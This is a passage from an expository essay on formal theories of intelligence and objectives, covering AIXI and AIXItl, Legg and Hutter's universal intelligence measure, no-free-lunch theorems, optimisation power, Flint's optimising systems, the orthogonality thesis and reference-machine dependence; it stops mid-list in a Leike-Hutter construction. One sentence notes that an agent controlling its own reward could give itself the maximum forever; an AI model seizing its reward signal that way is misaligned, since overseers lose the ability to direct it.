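### Unlimited compute and a reward

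An exam tests separate answers, but a superintelligence would also have to act over time. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. In each cycle, it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. To choose an action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The weights depend on the reference machine because a program's length does. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the weights require an infinite calculation.

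Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable version called AIXItl, where *t* is a limit on computing steps per cycle and *l* a limit on the length of programs. It works like this:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length *P*. Keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates the reward its policy can expect, and collect the programs they are about.
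2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. If a program runs out of time, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

The search needs the proofs because a bad program can output a high estimate. Without them, a chess program that moved at random but predicted it would win every game would replace a strong program that predicted it would win 60 per cent of its games.

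Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits whose reward estimates have a proof of the chosen length. Here, one agent is more intelligent than another if it can justify a higher estimate of its reward. A program that performs very well but can't prove its estimates may therefore rank below a worse one. AIXItl takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps per cycle, after about *P*² × 2ᴾ steps of preparation. If that much computation is available, and some program within the limits outperforms humans and has correspondingly high provable estimates, AIXItl will outperform humans too.

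So unlimited compute plus a reward is enough in theory. Like the dovetailing machine, AIXItl runs all the programs, but it also has a rule for choosing which one to obey. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes running all the programs as an elementary idea, like monkeys at typewriters, and says the crucial part is the criterion for selecting among them.

People on internet forums have argued about whether we would know what to do with an infinitely fast computer. The forum post *Dreams of AIXI* claims that a relatively simple brute-force algorithm would give universal intelligence on an infinite or nearly infinite machine. Sceptics object that even a machine that could do any finite number of steps in an instant couldn't compute AIXI, and that nobody knows whether a cut-down version would behave intelligently.

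Part of this dispute is about what "infinitely fast" means. A machine that could complete an infinite number of steps could run AIXI and solve the halting problem. A machine that did any finite computation instantly could do neither, but it could run AIXItl with arbitrarily high limits. The sceptics are therefore right about AIXI, and Hutter's theorem partly resolves their doubt about cut-down versions, but only if a good program with provable estimates exists.

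The owner of either machine would still have to say which outcomes earn a reward, and the optimists tend to pass over this quickly. Rewards that depend on the real world can also take time to arrive. An infinitely fast computer could play a billion games of chess against itself instantly, but it might have to wait months to learn whether a new drug had worked.

A commenter on *Dreams of AIXI* replied that our universe is too small to run the brute-force algorithm, because the memory needed just to list all programs of a given length grows exponentially with that length.

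### The Library of Turing

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) argues that the difficulty of finding a superintelligent program by search is a reason not to worry about superintelligence. *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in Turing's library"), his review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagines a library containing every possible program, modelled on the library of all possible books in a Jorge Luis Borges story. Most volumes are junk. One prints "Hello, world!", another is the 1960s chat program Eliza, and another, if thought is computation, describes Einstein's brain. Husfeldt accepts that some volume also holds a program far superior to any human brain. He thinks it would be smug to suppose that evolution on Earth has already built the best possible problem solver.

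He denies that we are bound to find this "monster" just because it exists. The Lisp program that prints "Hello, world!" is 23 characters long. A computer that had checked a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would still not have checked every 13-character program. Using millions of computers would extend the search by only a few characters. One can therefore accept that the monster exists without being concerned about meeting it.

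Husfeldt grants that there are better methods than exhaustive search, since evolution produced the human brain. He says evolution followed a gradient, a series of small improvements that leads towards intelligence. But he objects that we don't know how to recognise such a gradient or follow it efficiently. He also thought the field's turn from symbolic reasoning to statistical methods such as machine learning was unlikely to lead to intelligence.

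The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, replied that the library has structure. Without it, nobody could do better than exhaustive search, and nobody could write useful programs, which programmers do every day. He compares the case with an argument by William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, that evolution could never have found complex organisms among all possible DNA sequences. That argument works only if the sequences have no useful structure. Häggström and Husfeldt disagree about how far people can exploit the library's structure, and Häggström doesn't accuse Husfeldt of assuming it has none. He thinks evolution's success is encouraging, and adds that human programmers can make large, deliberate jumps that evolution can't.

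The "Hello, world!" program shows how much structure can shorten a search. If a verifier accepts only the complete program, an exhaustive search may have to try all 128²³ strings of 23 characters, or about 3 × 10⁴⁸. If the verifier instead reports how many characters are correct, the searcher can fix one position at a time and needs at most 23 × 128 = 2,944 tries. This example makes search unrealistically easy because the verifier already contains the answer. A useful objective has to give partial credit without already containing the answer, and there has to be a path along which each small change earns a little more credit.

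Häggström also questioned Husfeldt's remark that scaling is the whole problem in emulating larger brains. He expected the work of emulating a brain to grow roughly in proportion to its size, or as a low power of it, but not exponentially. Husfeldt answered in the comments that he had never claimed exponential growth. He estimated that even if the work grew only as the square of the number of neurons, emulating Einstein might take 100 billion computers. Another commenter pointed out that a neuron has only about a thousand connections, and Husfeldt agreed that he had no particular reason for assuming the square. With a thousand connections per neuron, his lowest figure of a billion neurons, updated 100 times a second, gives an estimate of 100,000 computers. The estimate leaves out the difficulty of finding out what neurons do, as Husfeldt stressed. But emulation would avoid the search, because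 it copies a program that evolution has already found.

Progress in machine learning has since weakened Husfeldt's doubt about it. A reader of Häggström's blog objected at once that researchers were moving to statistical methods because they worked better. Two years later, Scott Aaronson wrote in his blog post *Quickies* (2017) that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that known learning methods would work so well on so many problems just by running on faster computers with more data. His example was a program that beat all humans at Go without training on any human games. He took AI risk more seriously as a result. Since then, machine learning has also produced language models that can write essays and working computer code.

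Neural networks are usually trained by following a gradient. The training program measures the network's error, works out which small change to each of its adjustable numbers would reduce the error, and makes those changes. A network with a million such numbers of 16 bits each is one of 2 to the power of 16 million possible networks, yet training can reach a good one without listing the others. Husfeldt's arithmetic is still correct for exhaustive search, but machine learning turned out to be a much better way to search the possible programs than he expected. This doesn't settle how far training can go, since a series of small improvements can reach a point where no small change helps.

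### Does computational complexity set a limit?

Husfeldt was also pessimistic because, for many problems that look easy, decades of research have found nothing better than exhaustive search. The standard examples are NP-hard problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. Häggström agrees, but doesn't see why this should stop anyone from finding a superintelligent program, since people do many wonderful things without solving such problems in general.

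Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to a broader version of the argument. On this view, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best AI would then solve only slightly larger cases than humans do, gain only slightly from them, and make little difference to the world. Ramez Naam, one of the critics Branwen answers, gives a numerical example. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

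Branwen mainly replies that the hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, which an agent rarely needs. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows lines painted on the floor.

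Branwen adds that the theory deliberately ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same limits and still differ greatly in speed. How much extra speed helps depends on the problem. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, a computer 100 times faster can handle a problem ten times larger. If the work doubles with each added item, the same computer can handle only six or seven more items. He also argues that small advantages can have large effects when they compound or when many copies of an AI share them.

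*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson as saying that complexity limits plausibly apply to human brains as well as computers, and that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat us, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. Similarly, no grandmaster can beat the best chess programs, although they too can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

### No free lunch

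No learning method has an advantage on a set of problems that has no structure. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise for learners, which are procedures that take labelled examples and predict the labels of new ones. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible way of assigning two labels to the examples counts equally, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on examples it hasn't seen.

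For example, suppose a learner sees that email A is spam and email B is not, and has to predict whether email C is spam. Two ways of labelling all three emails fit what it has seen, one where C is spam and one where it isn't. If both count equally, either prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true whatever the labels on A and B, and for any number of emails. A companion theorem shows that no search method that avoids repeating candidates does better than trying them blindly, when results are averaged equally over all possible ways of scoring the candidates.

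The theorem depends on the equal weighting, under which the labels already seen give no evidence about the rest. Another version doesn't assume equal weighting, but it proves only that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner does perfectly.

The AI researcher François Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem in an essay arguing that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. Aaronson found this argument unpromising, because the theorem shows only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem, which is trivial. He is right that the theorem sets no useful limit on AI. A superintelligence has to do better than people at the tasks people face, such as diagnosing illnesses or proving theorems, and these are nothing like guessing random labels.

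*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the difference precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, but almost all long strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Weighting all problems equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on patternless ones.

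Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem for random labels. With high probability, any model that predicts such labels better than guessing must contain at least about as many bits as it saves in encoding them. A model of 10,000 bits, given a million random labels, can therefore save at most about a hundredth of a bit per label. The researchers also used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need.

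Researchers have also found that one kind of model can suit very different data. They rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images, and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks still learned, although the tables had no spatial pattern, and there were mathematical guarantees that their error was lower than guessing would give. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions, and even language models with random, untrained settings did so to some extent. These experiments cover a limited choice of datasets and simple sequences, but they are evidence against the idea that every subject needs its own specially designed learner.

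All of this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. A learner that favors simple patterns does well on simple data and poorly on data where the simple guess is wrong. This built-in preference is called an inductive bias, and a learner needs one that fits its problems to do better than guessing. Universality doesn't provide it, because a universal machine can run a learner that favors simple patterns as readily as one that favors complex ones. Levin search also has an inductive bias, because it gives short programs more time, and which programs count as short depends on the reference machine.

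## Why definitions of intelligence need an objective

Levin search needs a verifier, and AIXItl needs a reward. The main formal definitions of intelligence also include an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, although they use it in different ways. This suggests that both the search for an intelligent program and intelligence itself require a standard of success.

An objective can measure a process from outside without affecting it. When it works inside the process, keeping some states and discarding others, it is a cause and therefore a selection basis. For example, a judge at a village show who ranks apples by taste only measures them, but a grower who plants only the seeds of the tastiest apples uses the same ranking to change the orchard over the years.

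### Scoring results from outside

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. The definitions mention abilities such as adapting to new situations, profiting from experience and succeeding in life. Legg and Hutter argue that success implies a goal, and they informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

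Their formal version uses the same cycle of actions, observations and rewards as AIXI, with each reward between 0 and 1. A goal built into the agent would limit it to that goal, and a dog or a simple program couldn't understand a goal explained in words. Using rewards avoids both problems. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the agent should always guess "one". If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "two" is right 81 per cent of the time, and an agent that notices this will switch to guessing "two".

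The full measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions;
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way;
- E is the set of all environments that a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
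- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which depends on the reference machine;
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

As in AIXI, each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a 5-bit description and a complex one with a 10-bit description. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in the simple environment and a tenth in the complex one scores about 0.016. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. AIXI has the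 highest possible score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection is to the weights, and a definition with different weights would still need rewards to multiply by them.

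Without rewards, Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence would have nothing to measure. They describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing does as well as any other. If all environments were like this, AIXI and a blank memory would get the same score.

Even when an agent's objective is to earn rewards, someone has to decide how much early and late rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after cycle 640. Which agent is better depends on how long the observer is willing to wait. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by capping the total reward in each environment, so how much the early cycles matter depends on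 the environment.

Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without an objective, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This argument is about measurement and doesn't show that such an agent is impossible. A chess grandmaster who refuses to play again may keep her ability. But we can't describe that ability without mentioning games she would win if she tried, and winning is an objective.

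Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, scores a single outcome instead of an average over environments. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose 1,024 closed boxes hold different prizes, from $1 to $1,024, and a contestant picks the box with $1,024. Only one of the 1,024 outcomes is that good, so the score is log₂(1,024/1) = 10 bits. Picking $1,023 would score 9 bits, and picking $513 would score 1 bit. Now suppose the amounts are bills the contestant has to pay. All 1,024 outcomes are now at least as good as a $1,024 bill, so the same choice scores log₂(1,024/1,024) = 0 bits. A choice therefore has no score until someone ranks the outcomes.

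The calculation also needs to include how likely each outcome is without optimisation. Counting the boxes assumes that each is equally likely to be picked. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, represents these probabilities with an explicit default distribution, which can describe what would happen if nobody acted. If the $1,024 box stood by the door and half of all careless visitors took it, picking it would score only 1 bit.

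Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the number of attempts doesn't affect the score. A contestant who opens every box and keeps the best gets the same 10 bits as one who works out from a clue where the money is. Another reader asked how the power being measured differs from wealth, which also helps people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization" and doesn't equate it with bits. Efficiency distinguishes the two contestants, but judging it requires a measure of effort, which the formula doesn't include.

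Both measures use the ordering to compute a score. Yudkowsky intends the ordering to be the agent's own preferences, which would also help cause its actions, but the calculation works for any ordering, as in the example of the bills. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent receives the reward as a signal, so a learning agent can use it to guide its actions. An agent that acts at random ignores the signal but still gets a score.

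Legg and Hutter also recognise that the universe does not itself contain rewards for particular agents. Strictly speaking, they write, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret that state. In people, this interpretation happens internally, as when a burnt hand hurts. The goal system has to be separate because an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever.

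### Objectives at work inside a process

A high score can come from preparation instead of intelligence. François Chollet's example is a table that stores a good response to each situation in a video game and meets a new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, the table can master any game, but it can't handle situations very different from those it has stored. Similarly, if an engineer solves one item from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program, the program's correct answer reflects the engineer's intelligence.

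*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how much the tasks require it to generalise beyond that experience. Suppose two people who know the same card games learn a new one. If one plays well after ten games and the other needs a thousand to play equally well, the first is more intelligent on this task.

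In the formal version, the system writes a "skill program" for the task and improves it through training. Each training step goes like this:

1. The task produces a situation, such as a position in a game.
2. The skill program responds.
3. The task's scoring function returns a score and some feedback.
4. The system uses the feedback to update itself and writes a new skill program.

After training, the final skill program is evaluated in new situations without further help from the system. Only the scores count at this stage, and the feedback goes unused. The score measures how well the program performs, while feedback during training can influence which programs the system writes. The two are sometimes the same number, but feedback can also arrive late, reveal only part of the score or be empty. Chollet's definition requires an objective because it assumes that the system aims to write programs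 that score well, but he openly leaves out why the system would have that aim.

He also reports a case where reversing an objective changes how well people do. People are good at finding a short round trip through a small number of cities on a map. When researchers ask for the longest trip instead, people do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to keep going to the farthest city. Only the objective has changed, so how intelligent people look depends on whether the goal is a short trip or a long one.

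Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to start from a particular scope of tasks, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He proposes using tasks that matter to humans, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place all agents on a single scale. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

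Legg and Hutter had already argued against including efficiency in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. This is a good objection to dividing intelligence by brain size or computing power. It doesn't directly apply to Chollet's definition, because he divides by knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from few observations.

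Alex Flint's account of optimisation needs neither a score nor a designer. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system by three features:

- a target set of configurations;
- a larger set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, from which the system tends to move into the target set;
- a tendency to go on moving towards the target set after a disturbance.

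One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, the guesses are 1, 1.2, 1.33, 1.39, 1.41 and so on. If someone overwrites 1.33 with 1.8 while the program is running, the next guesses are 1.35 and 1.40, and the program still arrives at the same answer. It doesn't recover from every change, though. It converges to minus the square root of two if the new guess is negative and close to zero, and it stays at 0 if the new guess is exactly 0.

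A ball in a valley is an optimising system too, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. So is a tree, which keeps growing after losing a branch. A satellite isn't one, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one. The program that counts upwards forever isn't one either. If someone changes its current number from 50 to 7,000, it continues to 7,001, with no tendency to return to where it was.

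Flint writes that optimising systems are discovered rather than designed. The target set is an ordering with only two ranks, inside and outside, and the way the system moves determines which configurations are inside. Here the objective is a cause of the system's behaviour. An observer still has to decide which objects belong to the system, but the observer's wishes don't affect whether the satellite returns to the target set. Nobody has to set the target, though this alone doesn't make interesting targets likely to arise unprompted.

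Flint is defining optimisation, and the ball and the tree fit his definition without being intelligent. He also measures how easily a system can be given a new target. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different room, but no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place. To change the shape of a tree's leaves, you would have to alter the genes in all its cells. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense requires something like the robot's flexibility, because the same agent has to earn rewards for very different results.

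### Faster thinking and better thinking

Compute is not a direct factor in any of these orderings, so more of it raises a score only by improving results. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes a related distinction between a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, and an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level.

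He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are programs. If the computer that runs it becomes a thousand times faster, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants notice no difference, except that the world outside seems to slow down. They still make the same decisions in the same situations, so the speed explosion has not made them more intelligent.

Speeding up only the inhabitants gives them more time to think between events, so their decisions should improve. But they also receive less new information per thought, which may limit what the extra thinking can achieve. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the inhabitants more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Either way, as Hutter notes, more computation leads to better decisions only if the algorithm uses it well.

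The objective also determines how much room there is for improvement. In a world that consists only of games of noughts and crosses, a perfect player never loses, and no amount of computation can produce a better one. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but searching every line of play to the end to find it is infeasible, so faster computers can keep getting closer to it. No agent can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, so general intelligence, as they measure it, also has an upper limit. Hutter thinks humans are probably far below that limit, but says he can't rule out that they are close to it.

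Rescaling can make a bounded score appear to explode. If a perfect chess player scores 1, an improvement from 0.999 to 0.9999 looks tiny. Hutter points out that the formula 1/(1 − score) turns these figures into 1,000 and 10,000, although the games are the same. He finds the original scale more plausible. An ordering of players from worst to best isn't enough to determine how much better one is than another.

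Hutter links intelligence to goals through rationality. Reasoning alone isn't enough, because a program that prints one true statement after another, without prioritizing them or using them for anything, is "not too intelligent". Automated theorem provers could already do this in 2012. He concludes that if rationality is reasoning towards a goal, there is no intelligence without goals. This depends on equating intelligence with rationality, which he offers as a possibility, but the example is persuasive because a million true statements of the form "*n* + 1 is greater than *n*" would be almost worthless.

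### Goal-completeness

Liron Shapira, who writes about AI risk, has proposed goal-completeness as a counterpart to Turing-completeness. An AI is goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and choose actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Just as a universal machine can run any other machine's program, a goal-complete AI could pursue any other AI's goal.

Shapira uses the analogy to predict that AI will move from systems for particular tasks to systems that can pursue any goal. Early arcade games such as Breakout had circuits built for one game, whereas modern games, microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes all run software on general-purpose chips. Someone who understood universality in the 1970s could have predicted this change.

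Critics objected that an agent that tries random actions until it reaches the goal would also count as goal-complete, because it accepts any goal and eventually succeeds, even if it takes a very long time. Shapira replied that such an agent is a degenerate case and compared it with a Turing machine that lists every possible output. The critics answered that a machine has to stop at the right output to have computed it.

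The objection shows that the definition depends mostly on the word "effectively", since steering comes in degrees, whereas emulation is exact. An agent can open a safe with a thousand possible combinations by trying them all, but a safe with 300 binary switches has too many to try, just as there are too many 300-bit programs to search exhaustively. Trial and error can also make a goal impossible to achieve. If the goal is to keep a vase whole, a single bad action may break it.

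A second objection draws on the no-free-lunch theorems. Most possible goals specify a position for every atom in the universe, and averaged over all possible goals, a superintelligence would do no better than an agent that acts at random. Shapira replied that most Turing machines also produce enormous, almost random outputs that no real computer could print, yet people still consider laptops universal. This is a fair defence of a practical concept, but it means that "any goal" has to mean any goal from a range that people care about, much as Chollet's definition needs a scope.

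If the analogy holds, a goal-complete AI is like a universal machine without a program, because it has nothing to steer towards until someone gives it a goal.

### Can a rock have an objective?

Requiring an objective would be pointless if everything had one. We could say that a rock on a beach has the objective of staying where it is, which it achieves perfectly. We can find a fitting objective for any event in the same way. Whichever of the 1,024 boxes the contestant picks, some ordering ranks that box first, so every choice can score 10 bits.

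Yudkowsky replies that we should infer a goal only if it lets us predict more information than it takes to describe the goal. Suppose a coin lands in a random-looking sequence of heads and tails over 30 tosses, and someone suggests that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Describing the supposed goal takes 30 bits, the same as describing the sequence itself, and the goal doesn't help us predict the next toss. If a coin always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" predicts no more than "it always lands heads". But when we watch a strong chess player, we may be unable to predict a single move and still predict who will win. Knowing the player's goal then gives us information we couldn't easily get another way.

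This test also rules out choosing an ordering afterwards to fit whatever the agent did. An observer may infer an agent's preferences from some of the evidence but has to test them on the rest. An observer who sees the contestant pick the largest prize in five rounds can predict the sixth choice, but inventing a new ordering for every round would give them no basis for a prediction.

Yudkowsky accepts that his test depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict people from the workings of their brains, as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without referring to their goals. But people would presumably still have goals. The test is therefore better for judging when it is useful to describe something as having a goal than for deciding whether it has one.

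Flint's definition depends much less on who is watching. If someone moves the rock a metre along the beach, it stays there, so there is no wider basin from which it returns to its target. He gives the same answer to a puzzle about a bottle cap, which seems to hold water molecules in a small set of positions by keeping them in the bottle. A molecule already outside shows no tendency to go back in. *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Armstrong, uses an informal version of this test, in which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

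The ball in the valley and a heating system both pass these tests. Commenters on *Thoughts On The Relationship Between Life and Intelligence* argued about whether a thermostat has the goal of a steady temperature. One pointed out that it would respond the same way without a heater connected. Flint's approach suggests attributing the goal to the thermostat, heater and house together, because they return to the set temperature after someone opens a window, while the thermostat alone does not.

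So the tests exclude rocks but still admit some very simple systems. This isn't a problem, because having an objective isn't enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter also choose the rewards before the agent acts. A rock would receive some reward in environments that reward doing nothing, but it would also do nothing in all the others.

### Prediction without a goal

A program that predicts or compresses text seems to be a better counterexample, because it might contain a great deal of knowledge about the world without having a goal. According to Legg and Hutter, the computer scientist Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, and the Hutter Prize later set the task of compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. In 2007 the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people could reach about 1 bit by using their knowledge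 of the world.

Compression and prediction are equivalent. If a program gives the next character a probability of 1/2, storing that character takes 1 bit, and at a probability of 1/8 it takes 3 bits. A program that predicted human conversation extremely well could produce the replies a person would be likely to give, so it could pass Turing's imitation game.

But these tests already rank fewer bits as better. Reversing that ranking would make the best compressor the worst, just as the bills turned 10 bits into 0. Anyone who calls a predictor intelligent means that it predicts well, and so judges it by a standard. If the predictor learned by reducing its errors, the same ranking also shaped its training.

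The objection holds for the finished program. After training, a predictor may simply turn inputs into outputs, without steering towards anything. Flint, for example, counts a face-recognition network as an AI system but not as an optimising system. An intelligent program therefore does not need to contain an objective while it runs, unless intelligence also requires action.

Legg and Hutter prefer tests of intelligence in which the agent's actions affect what happens next, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Even with a perfect weather forecast, an agent deciding whether to close the windows has to compare the predicted results of closing them and leaving them open, and for that it needs a way to rank the results. AIXI gets this ranking from its reward. Whether a pure predictor counts as intelligent is partly a matter of definition, but a superintelligence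 that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks would also have to plan.

### Which objective?

None of this determines what the objective has to be. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Armstrong considers this false if taken literally, because an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if it takes twenty years to check what its goal is. He defends a restricted version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for it to handle.

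Armstrong's simplest argument for the orthogonality thesis is that AIXI and its computable relatives work with any reward signal they are given. He adds that anyone who denies the thesis for a particular goal must claim that even a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive could never build an efficient agent with that goal. That is a strong claim, but showing that it is implausible doesn't prove that every such agent is possible. The thesis is about which agents can exist, not which ones people are likely to build. Armstrong expects designers' methods to reach only a narrow range of goals, and warns that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

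## How the choice of machine changes measured intelligence

Levin search, AIXI and Legg and Hutter's measure all favour short programs, and the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A machine without a built-in command for dealing cards needs a longer program to describe a card game than a machine with one, so using it gives the game less weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. How much this matters depends on whether the weights guide a system that only predicts or one that also acts.

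### Program length and the invariance theorem

Write K_U(*s*) for the Kolmogorov complexity of string *s*, the length of the shortest program that prints it, when U is the reference machine. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a number *c* such that, for every string *s*,

|K_U(*s*) − K_V(*s*)| ≤ *c*

The proof relies on emulation. U can run any program written for V with a translator in front of it, so U's shortest program for *s* is at most as long as V's plus the translator. The same is true in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer translator, which depends on the two machines but not on the string.

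Suppose *c* is 2,000 bits, so that switching machines can change a string's complexity by up to that amount. This is 0.2 per cent of the complexity of a string whose shortest program has a million bits, but forty times the complexity of one whose shortest program has 50 bits. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* observes that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short strings, for which the constant matters.

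He also shows how large the constant can be. If the results of a million coin tosses are written as a string of 0s and 1s, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits to print it. A second machine could be designed to print this exact string when its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. On the second machine, the random string has a complexity of 1 bit, and the other programs are only one bit longer than on the ordinary machine. Most people would call the second machine unnatural, but it still satisfies the definition of a universal machine.

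### Predicting without acting

A predictor can recover from a badly chosen machine because it receives the next piece of data whatever it predicted. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff designed the ideal predictor that AIXI extends. Like AIXI, it halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what it would predict after a row of zeros. "Print 0 forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then 1 forever" on an ordinary machine, but the reverse is true on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine.

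Suppose there are only two programs, and the one that switches to 1 after ten zeros is ten bits shorter than the one that prints only zeros. After ten zeros both programs fit the data, and the predictor gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next digit will be 1. If the next digit is 0, the program that switches is ruled out, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. A gruesome machine could also favour programs that switch after 20 or 30 zeros, but it has a limited number of short codes to give them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the general result that, on any computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant number of errors.

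This guarantee is less reassuring in practice. If the constant is a million errors, it is little help to someone who needs a forecast for tomorrow. The guarantee also applies only to the ideal predictor, which no computer can run. Neth uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show a problem with computable approximations. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each new digit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing the opposite digit, but the predictor never learns the pattern. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence. Two approximations based on different machines may fail on different sequences, so they are not guaranteed ever to agree, even if they see the same data forever.

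### An agent that never checks

An agent that acts has a more serious problem, because it sees only the results of its own actions. If someone always uses the right-hand door because they falsely believe the left-hand one leads to a fire, they will never discover their mistake. According to *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, this difference between an active agent and a passive predictor is why it is difficult to prove that AIXI acts optimally.

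Leike and Hutter turned the problem into a theorem. Choose almost any rule for acting that a program can follow, such as "do nothing". They construct weights that make AIXI obey the rule:

1. Start with ordinary weights, which give every computable environment some weight.
2. Add an environment that behaves just as the ordinary weights predict while the agent obeys the rule. After the first act of disobedience, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".
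3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

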